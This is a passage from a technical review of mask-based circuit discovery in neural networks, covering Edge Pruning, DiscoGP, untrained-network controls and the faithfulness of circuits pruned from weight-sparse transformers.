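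Another of their appendices weakens the first reason. In the network with two sums, they inverted the mask for one sum in the hidden layers and left the input and output layers unmasked. The network still got about 90% on both sums, including the one whose weights they had deleted. They infer that the hidden layers contain an ensemble of subnetworks that can each solve the task fairly well. So training does not always leave a single candidate. These subnetworks may all add in the same way. The mask would then be right about the operation and wrong only in presenting one copy as the whole mechanism.

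The search was consistent, at least in small image classifiers. Csordás and colleagues learned a mask twice for each of 100 pairings of a network with two image classes. On average, 93% of the weights that appeared in either mask appeared in both. The repeated searches would have disagreed more if those classifiers had contained many equally good subnetworks.

### Subroutines inside a task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to look for the steps of a computation, and ran the untrained control on the same tasks. Their networks had to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In one task, three of the pictures showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task with one subroutine that checks "inside" and another that checks "touching", or with a stored template for the combination.

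After training a network on the combined rule, Lepori and colleagues froze it and learned a mask for a single subroutine, using a task where only "inside" mattered. The mask's values started between 0 and 1 and gradually hardened into zeros and ones. They then tested the resulting subnetwork on pictures that broke only the "inside" rule and pictures that broke only the "touching" rule. If the network contains a separate part for "inside", the subnetwork should do well on the first set and badly on the second, and deleting the subnetwork from the full network should have the opposite effect.

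They tried this with two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, on combinations of "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. They also used a four-layer version of BERT on sentences in which two words have to agree, as in "the house near the fields is on fire". The masks kept from 0.2% to about 42% of the weights they covered.

Lepori and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, and in all of them the subnetwork did significantly better on its own subroutine than on the other one. The deletion results were in the same direction, but by their table only eight of the 16 were significant at the 5% level. Sometimes only one of a task's two subroutines seemed to have its own part of the network. For example, in the task that combined "touching" with the number of shapes, ResNet-50 appeared to handle "touching" in a small separate subnetwork and to spread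 the counting more widely.

As a control, Lepori and colleagues trained masks with the same procedure on randomly initialized ResNet-50 and BERT models. Only the mask was trained, so a trained output layer could not have affected the comparison. Masks on random networks also produced subnetworks that computed one subroutine and not the other. The difference between trained and random networks was significant at the 5% level for none of the six ResNet-50 subroutines and three of the four BERT subroutines. However, the signs of the coefficients suggest that the random networks had the more specialized subnetworks.

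These tasks are also narrower than the image classification in the supermask experiments, and closer to the tasks that circuit researchers study. A subnetwork that detects whether one shape lies inside another would look like a plausible circuit, but mask training found one about as readily in a random ResNet-50 as in a trained one.

Deletion separated trained from random networks much better. Removing the subnetwork from a random ResNet-50 left it at chance on both subroutines, whereas a trained network often kept the other subroutine. In the random BERT models, deletion often hurt the other subroutine more than the one the mask had been trained on, the opposite of what we would expect if the subroutines used separate parts of the network. Trained and random networks differed significantly after deletion in three of the six ResNet-50 cases and in all four BERT cases. The three exceptions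 were both subroutines of the inside-and-touching task and the counting subroutine of the counting-and-touching task.

Deletion works better as a test because a random network can't do either subroutine before masking, so it has no ability that could survive. The deletion result depends on what the rest of the network does, whereas the subnetwork's own score depends only on what the search put together. Deletion still doesn't show that the subnetwork computes "inside" in the same way when it runs as part of the full network. And where a mask keeps 40% of the weights, deleting them leaves a network that is no longer close to the intact one.

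The comparison with random networks was also slightly uneven. For each trained network and subroutine, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 search settings and chose the one whose deletion results on validation data looked most like what separate parts would produce. They reused these settings for the random networks to keep the comparison as close as possible, but a separate search for the random networks might have narrowed the gap. They also had only three trained networks for each task, so the significance tests are imprecise and could err in either direction.

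Repeated searches agreed more for "inside" than for counting. Lepori and colleagues learned three masks for each subroutine in one ResNet-50, and divided the number of weights in all three masks by the number in at least one. This overlap was at least 96% in every layer for "inside", but between 13% and 52% for counting. By this measure, the "inside" mask looks like something the search found in the network, while the counting mask looks more like one of many possible choices, though noise in the searches could also explain the disagreement.

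### Masks in place of fine-tuning

Some researchers use masks to teach trained networks new tasks. According to Cao and colleagues, Mallya and colleagues found in 2018 that a network trained on ImageNet could perform new tasks once a binary mask over its weights had been learned. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues, and separately Radiya-Dixit and Wang, showed that masks could replace fine-tuning for language models.

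A network trained on ImageNet has useful features, such as edge and texture detectors, but it was never trained to do the new task. A mask that makes it do the task combines trained parts into a computation. A researcher who didn't know the masked network's history could easily mistake this computation for a mechanism that training had produced.

The untrained control would not reveal the mistake. A random network has no good edge detectors, so a mask will probably do worse on it than on the trained network. That gap would show only that training produced something useful for the task, though it would look like evidence that the trained network has a mechanism for performing the task.

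The experiment on BERT has the same structure as these uses. BERT learned to fill in missing words, and Cao and colleagues used a mask to turn it into a parser. They say they aim to reveal what a model already captures, not to teach it new tasks, but the search is the same in both cases. Neither the scores nor the control can show whether BERT parses sentences when it fills in missing words or merely contains information from which a mask and an output layer can make a parser.

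Lepori and colleagues trained their networks on the combined rule, which makes the networks more likely to contain the subroutines. But the mask search still used a new task, because the mask had to accept pictures where one object was inside another without touching it. During training, only pictures where the objects met both conditions had counted as following the rule. They tested the finished subnetworks on pictures that fit the original rule, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

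### The argument from untrained networks

Researchers still use masks to find circuits. Gao and colleagues, for example, prune their sparse transformers "to isolate the part responsible for the task". In 2026, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* cited the results on random networks as a reason to doubt circuits found this way. It tested this concern on trained models, partly with a nonsense task, but not on untrained ones.

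1. Mask searches find subnetworks that perform tasks in untrained networks.
2. An untrained network has no mechanism for performing those tasks.
3. So a search can succeed where there is no mechanism, and success alone is not evidence of one.

The first step is well supported for image classification, and Lepori and colleagues' control extends it to narrow tasks such as detecting whether one shape lies inside another. It doesn't hold for every task and kind of mask. On the fully random BERT, a neuron mask with a trained output layer scored only 30.83 on named entities, compared with 87.94 on the trained model. How far the first step applies to a circuit search depends on the size of the switches, the number of parts kept and the difficulty of the task.

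The second step relies on defining a circuit as something that the intact network uses. An untrained network has no such circuit for the task, because it does no better than chance. It does contain a mechanism in another sense, since the theorems in the previous section guarantee that a large enough untrained network has a subnetwork for practically any task.

The conclusion is about how much a successful search should change one's mind. Let $U$ be the claim that the intact network uses the computation that the masked network performs, and let $S$ be the event that the search succeeds. By Bayes' rule,

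$$\frac{P(U \mid S)}{P(\text{not } U \mid S)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \cdot \frac{P(S \mid U)}{P(S \mid \text{not } U)} .$$

Suppose $U$ starts with a probability of 50%, and the search succeeds 95% of the time when $U$ is true. If the search also succeeds on 90% of untrained networks, where $U$ is false, a success raises the probability of $U$ to only 51%. If it succeeds on 5% of untrained networks, a success raises the probability to 95%.

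The second figure is too optimistic, though, because it is based on untrained networks, and the relevant comparison is with *trained* networks that don't use the computation. The masks that replace fine-tuning suggest that searches succeed more often on those, since the trained features help. If the success rate there is 60%, the probability of $U$ rises only to 61%. So an untrained control that succeeds is strong grounds for doubt, but one that fails is much less reassuring than it seems.

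### Three replies

Defenders of masks can point out that in most of these comparisons trained networks do better, often with fewer parts. Cao and colleagues' masks scored higher on the trained BERT on every task, and Béna and Goodman's did substantially better on trained networks. The nonsense task needed about 30 nodes, against about 10 for an ordinary task on pronouns. The size of the advantage is more informative than a yes-or-no answer, because a circuit that is much smaller or more accurate than anything the search can make from random weights can't owe everything to the search. But the advantage may come from useful features rather than a finished mechanism, and Lepori and colleagues' ResNet-50 results show that it can be absent. The comparison also depends on a well-scaled control. Ramanujan and colleagues found that a modest change in the scale of random weights sharply reduced what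 a mask could do with them, so a badly scaled random copy will make the trained network look better than it should.

Csordás and colleagues reply that training leaves fewer alternative subnetworks, and the evidence for this is stronger in some networks than in others. The half-masked networks and the 93% overlap between repeated searches support it. The network that still computed a sum after losing the weights chosen for it is evidence against it, as is the low overlap between the counting masks in ResNet-50. Training also doesn't reduce the number of possible masks, and the trained weights still include many different numbers from which a search can pick subsets with the sums it needs. Training probably makes the network's own solution easier for gradient descent to find, because that solution already works, and this may matter more than the number of alternatives.

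The third reply comes from a comment under the LessWrong post. The commenter argued that someone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but that this doesn't prove that looking at a screw reveals nothing about its purpose. The commenter also took the results on random networks to be the lottery ticket hypothesis. Someone responded that lottery tickets are trained after the search finds them, unlike the subnetworks in the cited results, and the commenter conceded the point. The analogy still works just as well for untrained subnetworks.

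The analogy is right that a usable screw is informative, because its shape explains how it can hold two boards together. Likewise, the wiring of a subnetwork explains how it performs its task, wherever it came from. The argument from untrained networks is about whether the part did that job in the original machine. Someone who cuts a screw out of a machine containing a lot of metal can see that it would hold boards together, but not whether it held anything in the machine. Screws in a hardware shop are different because people made them for that purpose, so finding one there is already evidence of its purpose. A mask search selects a subnetwork for how well it performs the task, so good performance doesn't show that the full network used it that way.

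## Masks over the edges of a transformer

In the experiments so far, each switch turned off a weight, a neuron or a larger block of weights. Researchers who study transformers more often describe a circuit as attention heads and MLP layers connected by edges, and the obvious mask for such a circuit has one switch per edge. An edge mask controls which earlier outputs reach a head without changing the weights inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues developed this idea into a method called Edge Pruning and ran it on networks ranging from tiny hand-programmed transformers to a language model with 13 billion weights.

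### How Edge Pruning works

Bhaskar and colleagues split each attention head into four nodes. The query, key and value nodes each receive earlier outputs through their own edges, and the output node sends the result onward. The mask can therefore let an earlier head influence where a later head attends without influencing what the later head copies. With heads split this way, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

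The method uses interchange ablation, so it needs pairs of prompts: a clean one, and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. For each pair, the method first runs the intact network on the corrupted prompt and stores every node's output $\tilde y_j$. It then runs the masked network on the clean prompt, where node $i$ computes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j \text{ before } i} \big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big]\Big).$$

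The bracket is the blend of normal and corrupted outputs described earlier, $f_i$ is the node's function with its original weights, and the sum includes the token embeddings. The stored outputs stay fixed during this second run. The clean outputs $y_j$ depend on the mask because node $j$ also received a masked sum.

Edge Pruning stores the outputs of earlier nodes separately, in what Bhaskar and colleagues call a disentangled residual stream, because later nodes that keep different edges need different sums. Suppose one early node outputs 5 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and another outputs 2 and 1. A removed edge carries the corrupted output, so a later node that keeps only its edge from the first receives 5 + 1 = 6, and one that keeps only its edge from the second receives −1 + 2 = 1. An ordinary residual stream holds one running total, which would be 7 on the clean prompt,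 and can't supply both 6 and 1. Storing the outputs separately takes much more memory than a single total, because the number of stored outputs grows with every layer.

With edge masks alone, the search had trouble getting beyond low sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues then gave every node a mask value of its own and multiplied the two:

$$\tilde z_{ji} = z_{ji} \times z_j .$$

A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, so turning off its node mask removes all of them at once. Node masks can remove edges that the edge masks would have kept, but they can't restore any.

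Both sets of mask values follow the hard concrete distribution. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the intact and masked networks, plus a sparsity penalty. At the end of training, a threshold rounds every mask value to 0 or 1, so each edge of the finished circuit carries either the clean output or the corrupted one. A typical run on GPT-2 small took about 45 minutes.

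### Tests on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with two methods that don't learn a mask. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes through the edges one by one and removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once from a gradient. If $x_i$ is the input to node $i$, the estimated change in the loss from corrupting the edge is

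$$(\tilde y_j - y_j)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i},$$

and the circuit consists of the edges with the largest estimates. Both methods judge edges one at a time. Suppose two edges deliver the same signal and either is enough. Cutting one changes nothing, so EAP may score both near zero and drop both. ACDC drops whichever it tries first and then has to keep the other. A mask search can lower both values together, in which case the loss rises and the gradient pushes at least one of them back up.

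The four tasks gave these results:

- On the name task with a single sentence template, Edge Pruning matched the other methods at low sparsity and did better at high sparsity.
- On the name task with 30 templates, its circuit with 98.8% of edges removed was as faithful as ACDC's with 96.8% removed, which means it needed 2.65 times fewer edges.
- On "greater than", where the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year, it was considerably more faithful than both.
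- On choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, it was level with them at low sparsity and slightly ahead at high sparsity.

The gap was widest on the tasks with more varied prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that judging edges one at a time is good enough when there are few prompts or possible answers.

The methods were also compared on the name task with 100,000 training examples and 96.6% of the edges removed, which leaves about 1,100. Edge Pruning reached a divergence of 0.20 in 51 minutes. At that divergence, the circuit typically gives a token drawn from the model's predictions about 82% of the probability the model gives it. EAP took 3.4 hours and reached 3.78, which is worse than the roughly 0.69 a circuit would score by splitting its probability evenly between the two names. ACDC was too slow for a dataset of this size. With 400 examples, it took over 11 hours and reached 0.88.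 EAP's advantage is speed on small datasets, since it needed 21 seconds for 200 examples.

Two more tests used transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuits are known. One program computes what fraction of the symbols so far are x's, and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. This is reassuring about the optimizer, but a compiled network contains little besides its program, so there are few other circuits a mask could select. The penalty for the list-reversing program was hard to set at first, and runs tended to remove too few or too many edges until Bhaskar and colleagues made them longer. It is easy to tell when the penalty is right if the correct circuit is known, but in a real language model it isn't known.

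Besides checking that a circuit's outputs matched the model's, Bhaskar and colleagues measured how much removing each of the circuit's edges changed the output of the circuit and of the intact model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges that made no difference to the model made a small difference to the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the model has backup parts which the circuit lacks. A circuit that the mask had partly created would show the same pattern, so their advice to check any insight from a circuit on the full model is sensible.

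### A model with 3.9 million edges

CodeLlama-13B is a language model for programming, more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small. Bhaskar and colleagues searched it for circuits that evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". They ran one search with prompts that only give an instruction and another with prompts that contain three solved examples. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 processors. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

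| Network | Edges | Instruction prompts | Prompts with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3,872,820 | 82.00 | 89.25 |
| Circuit found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25 | 74.50 |
| Circuit found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75 | 87.25 |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50 | 68.25 |

Each circuit keeps less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within three points of the model on its own kind of prompt. The circuits share 653 edges, about 1,700 times as many as two random sets of these sizes would share. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. But random sets are a weak comparison, because both searches used the same optimizer and had to connect the same input to the same output in the same model. That alone would make the circuits overlap more than chance.

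The smaller circuit and the model also disagree more often than their accuracies suggest. On instruction prompts they gave the same answer 90% of the time. Since there are only two possible answers, the circuit must have been wrong and the model right on about 6.4% of questions, and the reverse on about 3.6%. These differences largely cancel in the accuracies, but 10% disagreement is a lot for a circuit that is meant to explain how the model arrives at its answers.

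A thousand edges are still too many to interpret by hand. In one small region of the circuit, a head in layer 8 attends from "and" or "or" to the word before it. A head in layer 10 attends from the word after the operator back to the operator, where it receives the first head's output. Bhaskar and colleagues guess that the pair evaluates the expression, but say confirming this would take further study. They also warn that even when its outputs match the full model's perfectly, "a circuit can misrepresent the necessary computations in the full model".

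### How mask methods compare now

Hard concrete masks are one way of learning which edges to keep. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed another, uniform gradient sampling. Each edge has a learned probability $\theta$ of belonging to the circuit. For every prompt in a batch, the method draws the edge's mask value as follows, with $w = \theta(1-\theta)$:

$$\alpha = \begin{cases} \text{a random number between 0 and 1} & \text{with probability } w\\ 1 & \text{with probability } \theta - w/2\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-\theta-w/2 .\end{cases}$$

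At $\theta = 0.5$, a quarter of the draws are fractions. At $\theta = 0.9$, only 9% are, and nearly all the rest are 1. The average of $\alpha$ is always $\theta$. The gradient for an edge comes only from the prompts where its value is a fraction, so edges with $\theta$ near 0.5 get the most information. On a typical prompt, most edges have a value of exactly 0 or 1. On the name task, Li and Janson found a circuit of 385 edges with a divergence of 0.22. The smallest ACDC circuit of similar quality had about twice as many edges. Their method also beat hard concrete masks over edges at every circuit size, but they did not test it against Edge Pruning with its node masks.

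Li and Janson can also train the values that replace the removed outputs. Each node gets one constant output, which the search learns along with the mask to minimize the loss. With 1,000 edges, the resulting circuits had a divergence 32% lower than with outputs from a corrupted prompt. Li and Janson think this suggests that other kinds of ablation make circuits look worse by feeding misleading signals into them. But GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP layers that each write 768 numbers, so the search trains about 120,000 values on top of the mask, and some of the improvement may come from fitting those values to the task.

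The most systematic comparison puts masks slightly behind gradient methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested circuits on four tasks in four language models, plus a model trained to contain a known circuit. They measure the faithfulness $f$ of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compute

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk ,$$

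where $k$ is the share of edges in the circuit and zero is the best score. The best method on average was EAP-IG, which improves on EAP by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. The only mask method in the comparison was uniform gradient sampling. On the name task it scored 0.03 in both GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, a model with 0.5 billion weights, compared with 0.03 and 0.02 for EAP-IG. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.20 against 0.08. It needed too much memory for the two larger models. Edge Pruning wasn't in the comparison.

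Mueller and colleagues' score is compatible with the earlier results in favour of masks, because it gives small circuits little weight. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges make up only a twentieth of the range it integrates over. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% on would score about 0.035, about the same as plain EAP on GPT-2 small. Bhaskar and colleagues found the largest advantage for masks at 1 to 3% of the edges, where it can hardly affect the score.

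Work since then has mostly improved the gradient methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective entries in a competition built on the benchmark combined several methods or filtered out parts whose contribution was unstable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient in attribution methods with RelP, a different way of assigning credit, and finds that it works well for edges in Llama 3.1, one of the models that were too large for uniform gradient sampling. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) offer 13 search algorithms in one software library and recommend EAP-IG as the default. Ten of the algorithms are variants of attribution patching, and only one, IBCircuit, learns a mask.

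Others still rank the mask methods first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) says that methods that optimize all the edges together tend to outperform the alternatives, and that the best reported results come from DiscoGP, which masks weights and edges together. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how each group tests its circuits.

### Masking weights and edges together

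DiscoGP comes from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. They argue that a weight mask alone leaves nearly all the connections between heads and layers in place, while an edge mask alone keeps every weight inside each head, including those that have nothing to do with the task. Their search therefore learns one switch per weight and one per edge. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparse}} .$$

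$L_{\text{faith}}$ rewards the circuit for giving a high probability to the answer that the intact model ranks first. It is between a task loss and an output-matching loss, because the target is the model's own answer but the loss keeps falling as the circuit becomes more confident than the model. $L_{\text{complete}}$ is lower when the network without the circuit spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. $L_{\text{sparse}}$ penalizes the share of weights and edges kept in the circuit.

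Yu and colleagues also ablate with zeros. They argue that patching in outputs from a corrupted prompt leaves too much of the original signal in place. On the name task, the signals on the edges for the clean and corrupted prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Under zero ablation, ACDC's circuits for the name task were right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with DiscoGP's edge-only version for comparison.

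| Task | ACDC | Edge mask | Joint mask | Weights kept (joint) | Edges kept (joint) | Network without joint circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 85.2 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 3.08 | 2.98 | 26.0 |
| Names | 51.6 | 100 | 100 | 1.79 | 2.03 | 49.2 |
| Facts | 0.1 | 96.6 | 98.5 | 3.25 | 2.09 | 0.31 |

The similarity of 0.996 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two prompts differ only in the names. Most of the signal should be the same, and the small part that differs may well carry the name. Corrupted prompts are used to remove that part and keep everything else. ACDC's circuits depend on the usual background signal from the rest of the network, which zero ablation removes.

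Zero ablation carries a greater risk of mask-created circuits than corrupted prompts do, as the string-closing example showed. Corrupted prompts still carry some risk, because a node may receive clean signals through one edge and corrupted signals through another, a combination that no real sentence produces. Li and Janson point out that such conflicting signals can make later parts of a network behave incoherently.

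The completeness term doesn't solve the problem either. An untrained network already performs at chance, and removing a circuit doesn't change that, so the term adds almost no penalty to the search.

### How much an edge mask can build

There are about $2^{13{,}800}$ ways to keep 1,041 of 3,872,820 edges, so the choice of edges in CodeLlama's smaller circuit can store up to 13,800 bits. The True or False answers to the 3,840 training questions take only 3,840 bits, so this mask, like the one on the clothing classifier, could have stored all of them several times over. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the circuit's accuracy on separate test questions, which rules out that it only stores the training answers, but the search could still have created the mechanism that answers them.

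Each bit of an edge mask gives less precise control than a bit of a weight mask. In the subset-sum argument, each target weight has its own set of random weights from which the mask selects. By contrast, an edge in GPT-2 small from one head to another head's query represents a 64-by-64 grid of connection strengths, and a single switch turns all 4,096 on or off. The input to any node is a vector of 768 numbers, but at most 157 edges lead into it, so the mask supplies at most about a fifth of a bit per number, far too little to produce an arbitrary input.

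Many circuit tasks can be solved without giving a node an arbitrary input. Choosing between "Mary" and "John" depends only on the difference between their logits, and every edge into the output contributes to that difference. A search could easily get one prompt right by dropping the edges that favor the wrong name. Getting thousands of prompts right is harder, because the same set of edges has to work for all the names and templates. That requires parts whose output varies correctly with the prompt. A trained model has such parts, but the intact model may or may not use them together.

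The joint masks have far more freedom than either of these arguments allows for edges. DiscoGP's circuit for the name task keeps about 660 edges, which take up to 4,700 bits to choose. It also keeps 1.79% of roughly 85 million weights, which take up to 11 million bits. Chen and colleagues found three edges that perform the name task under zero ablation. Choosing three edges from GPT-2 small takes only 42 bits, so nearly all of that ability must come from the trained weights inside the heads and layers. The intact network may still use that ability in some other way.

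### The control on untrained networks

To test a method like Edge Pruning, the control from the last section needs either a task loss or an output-matching loss whose target is the trained model's predictions. These two losses reward much the same outputs when the trained model nearly always gives the right answer. If the target were instead the untrained network's own predictions, the search would look for edges that reproduce random outputs, and a circuit that succeeded would have learned nothing about the task.

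Bhaskar and colleagues didn't run such a control. Mueller and colleagues got the "random" row in their results by giving random scores to the edges of a trained model, which tests the ranking and not the search. For joint masks, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* does include the control. It applies DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two transformers that turn recorded speech into vectors. The tasks include naming the vowel or consonant in a syllable, recognizing one of ten spoken keywords, and naming the speaker's emotion.

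The control freezes an encoder and an output layer, both with random weights, so the search can change only the mask. Another setting uses the trained encoder with a frozen random output layer, which makes the comparison fair. The "unmasked" column gives results for the trained encoder without a mask, with an output layer trained on the task. Figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Encoder and task | Possible answers | Trained, unmasked | Trained, masked | Random, masked |
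|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, vowels | 15 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 77.3 |
| HuBERT, consonants | 24 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 57.4 |
| HuBERT, keywords | 11 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 79.7 |
| HuBERT, emotions | 4 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 58.4 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, vowels | 15 | 55.3 | 85.3 | 74.3 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, consonants | 24 | 48.1 | 81.4 | 57.6 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, keywords | 11 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 78.1 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, emotions | 4 | 59.6 | 65.3 | 58.5 |

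The paper takes the gap between the last two columns as evidence that the circuits reflect what the encoders learned in training. It argues that a search that merely built circuits out of noise would do equally well on random encoders. As with BERT, the gap shows that training contributed something, but it doesn't show that the intact encoders use these circuits. Even a masked random encoder, in the last column, named 77% of the vowels, compared with about 7% for guessing, using no more than 8% of its weights and about 1% of its edges.

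On Wav2Vec 2.0, the masked random encoder scored higher than the unmasked trained encoder with a trained output layer, at 74.3% against 55.3% on vowels and 57.6% against 48.1% on consonants. Masking the trained encoder raised both of its scores by 30 points or more. The paper suggests that learning a mask adapts the network somewhat as fine-tuning does. If so, learning the mask added information about vowels to Wav2Vec 2.0, and the resulting circuit can't faithfully show how the encoder represented vowels before masking.

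These figures are weak evidence about masks over edges alone, because the paper includes no edge-only search on a random encoder. On the trained encoders, weight masks alone did about as well as joint masks, so the weight masks probably also created most of the circuit in the random encoders.

A fair test of Edge Pruning would keep the corrupted prompts and use a task loss on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. It would also need the larger query and key weights that Otsuka and colleagues used. Without them, random heads would probably attend too evenly for any choice of edges to make a head pick out a name, so the control would fail regardless of how much an edge mask can create.

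## How pruning changed the computation in weight-sparse transformers

A mask search on an untrained network shows how much a mask can create by itself, but finding out how a mask changed a trained network requires comparing the same nodes before and after pruning. This is difficult in ordinary language models, where each neuron connects to thousands of others and few neurons have a recognizable role. The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues published at OpenAI in November 2025 are much easier to inspect. In February 2026 Jacob Drori, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, trained similar models, pruned them in nearly the same way and compared the circuits with the intact models. His *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes nodes and attention heads that behaved differently after pruning.

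### Training a transformer with few weights

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code that other language models had written. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained. This let them make the networks wider without adding non-zero weights. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activation values at each location.

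Sparse weights discourage a network from spreading one concept over many neurons, because each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading language models.

The test of whether sparsity made the models easier to understand used 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string to predict whether ".add" or "+=" comes next. For each task, a mask over nodes was learned, with the removed nodes fixed at their mean activation (mean ablation). The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many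 edges as those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well.

For each combination of model and task, Gao and colleagues ran 256 mask searches while an automatic tuner adjusted settings such as the learning rate and the strength of the size penalty. The first results were generally poor and the last ones dramatically better. At every loss they tried, learned masks also gave much smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by gradient attribution. This could be because masks are better at locating the mechanism, or because they also find small circuits that the network doesn't use. The second explanation is possible because attribution scores come from the intact network, while a mask search isn't tied to what the intact network computes.

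### Evidence from the intact model

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps. First, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Then an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the last token, where it raises the score of the matching closing mark.

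Several of the checks on this circuit don't depend on the mask. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant in the full model, the loss on all kinds of Python text rose by 0.000026. Setting the query to zero raised it by 0.000147, so the constant preserves most of what the query does. Across the whole training text, one of the circuit's nodes was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They say they picked this node because it was so clean and that other nodes were less clean.

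The researchers used the circuit that counts list brackets to predict the model's failures on long lists, and then to find a second way to fool the model. An unmatched bracket anywhere before the list should raise the average that the circuit computes, so they put one in a code comment. The model then closed a flat list with two brackets, as if it were nested.

They also transferred a change in a circuit node from a sparse model to a dense one. They trained the two models together, along with maps that translate activations between them at every layer. One channel in the sparse model encodes the type of quotation mark. On a double-quoted string, they set this channel to the value it has in a single-quoted string. The translated change made the dense model much more likely to output a single quote. The same procedure worked less well on a second task, which depends on whether a line begins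 with "while" or "return".

Finally, they deleted the circuit's nodes from the otherwise intact model, and performance on the task collapsed. This shows that the model needs those nodes for the task, but not that it uses them the way the circuit does.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" uses mean ablation to support its claim that everything outside the circuit is irrelevant. The paper acknowledges the weakness of this method and says causal scrubbing would be preferable. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test because it lets a removed node take any value it has on the training text, not just the average, and the paper's circuits had much more difficulty passing it. The paper defends mean ablation by arguing that putting activations outside their usual range should harm performance far more often than it helps. This is plausible for a deletion chosen at random, but a mask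 search tries many deletions and keeps the ones that help, so rare exceptions can make up most of its result.

### Deleting half of a cancellation

Take a model that has to choose between "she" and "he", and let $x$ be +1 if the name in the prompt is female and −1 if it is male. Let $D$ be the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". Node A adds $2x$ to this difference and node B adds $-2x$. The rest of the network adds $r$, which doesn't depend on the name. In the intact network

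$$D = 2x - 2x + r = r ,$$

so the name makes no difference to the answer. A mask that deletes B leaves

$$D = 2x + r .$$

With $r = 0$, the intact network assigns each pronoun a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. The masked network assigns the right pronoun 88%, for a loss of 0.13, which meets Gao and colleagues' target. The mask doesn't change the remaining weights, but the classifier it leaves has no influence on the intact network's answer.

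Real networks needn't contain exact pairs like this one. If many nodes each add some multiple $c_i$ of $x$, training only has to get the total right, and the masked network computes

$$D = x\sum_{i \in K} c_i$$

for whichever set $K$ the mask keeps. Suppose five nodes have the multiples 0.9, −0.5, 1.4, −1.1 and −0.7, which add up to zero. Keeping the two positive ones gives $2.3x$, a good classifier. Keeping the three negative ones gives $-2.3x$, which always picks the wrong pronoun. This is the subset-sum argument again, with the outputs of trained nodes in place of random weights. A commenter under Drori's post, who works on splitting weights into simpler parts, has seen similar results. In a very large network of nodes, the commenter wrote, one can get almost any result from very few nodes by deleting important ones that cancel in just the right way.

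Mean ablation doesn't expose the problem. If half of the names are female, B's average output is zero, so replacing B with its average has the same effect as deleting it. An interchange ablation that takes B's output from a prompt with a name of the other gender is worse, because B then adds $+2x$ and the difference grows to $4x$. Drawing B's output from random prompts, which is roughly what causal scrubbing does, exposes the problem. Half of the time B adds $-2x$, which cancels the difference, and the average loss is 0.36, well above the target.

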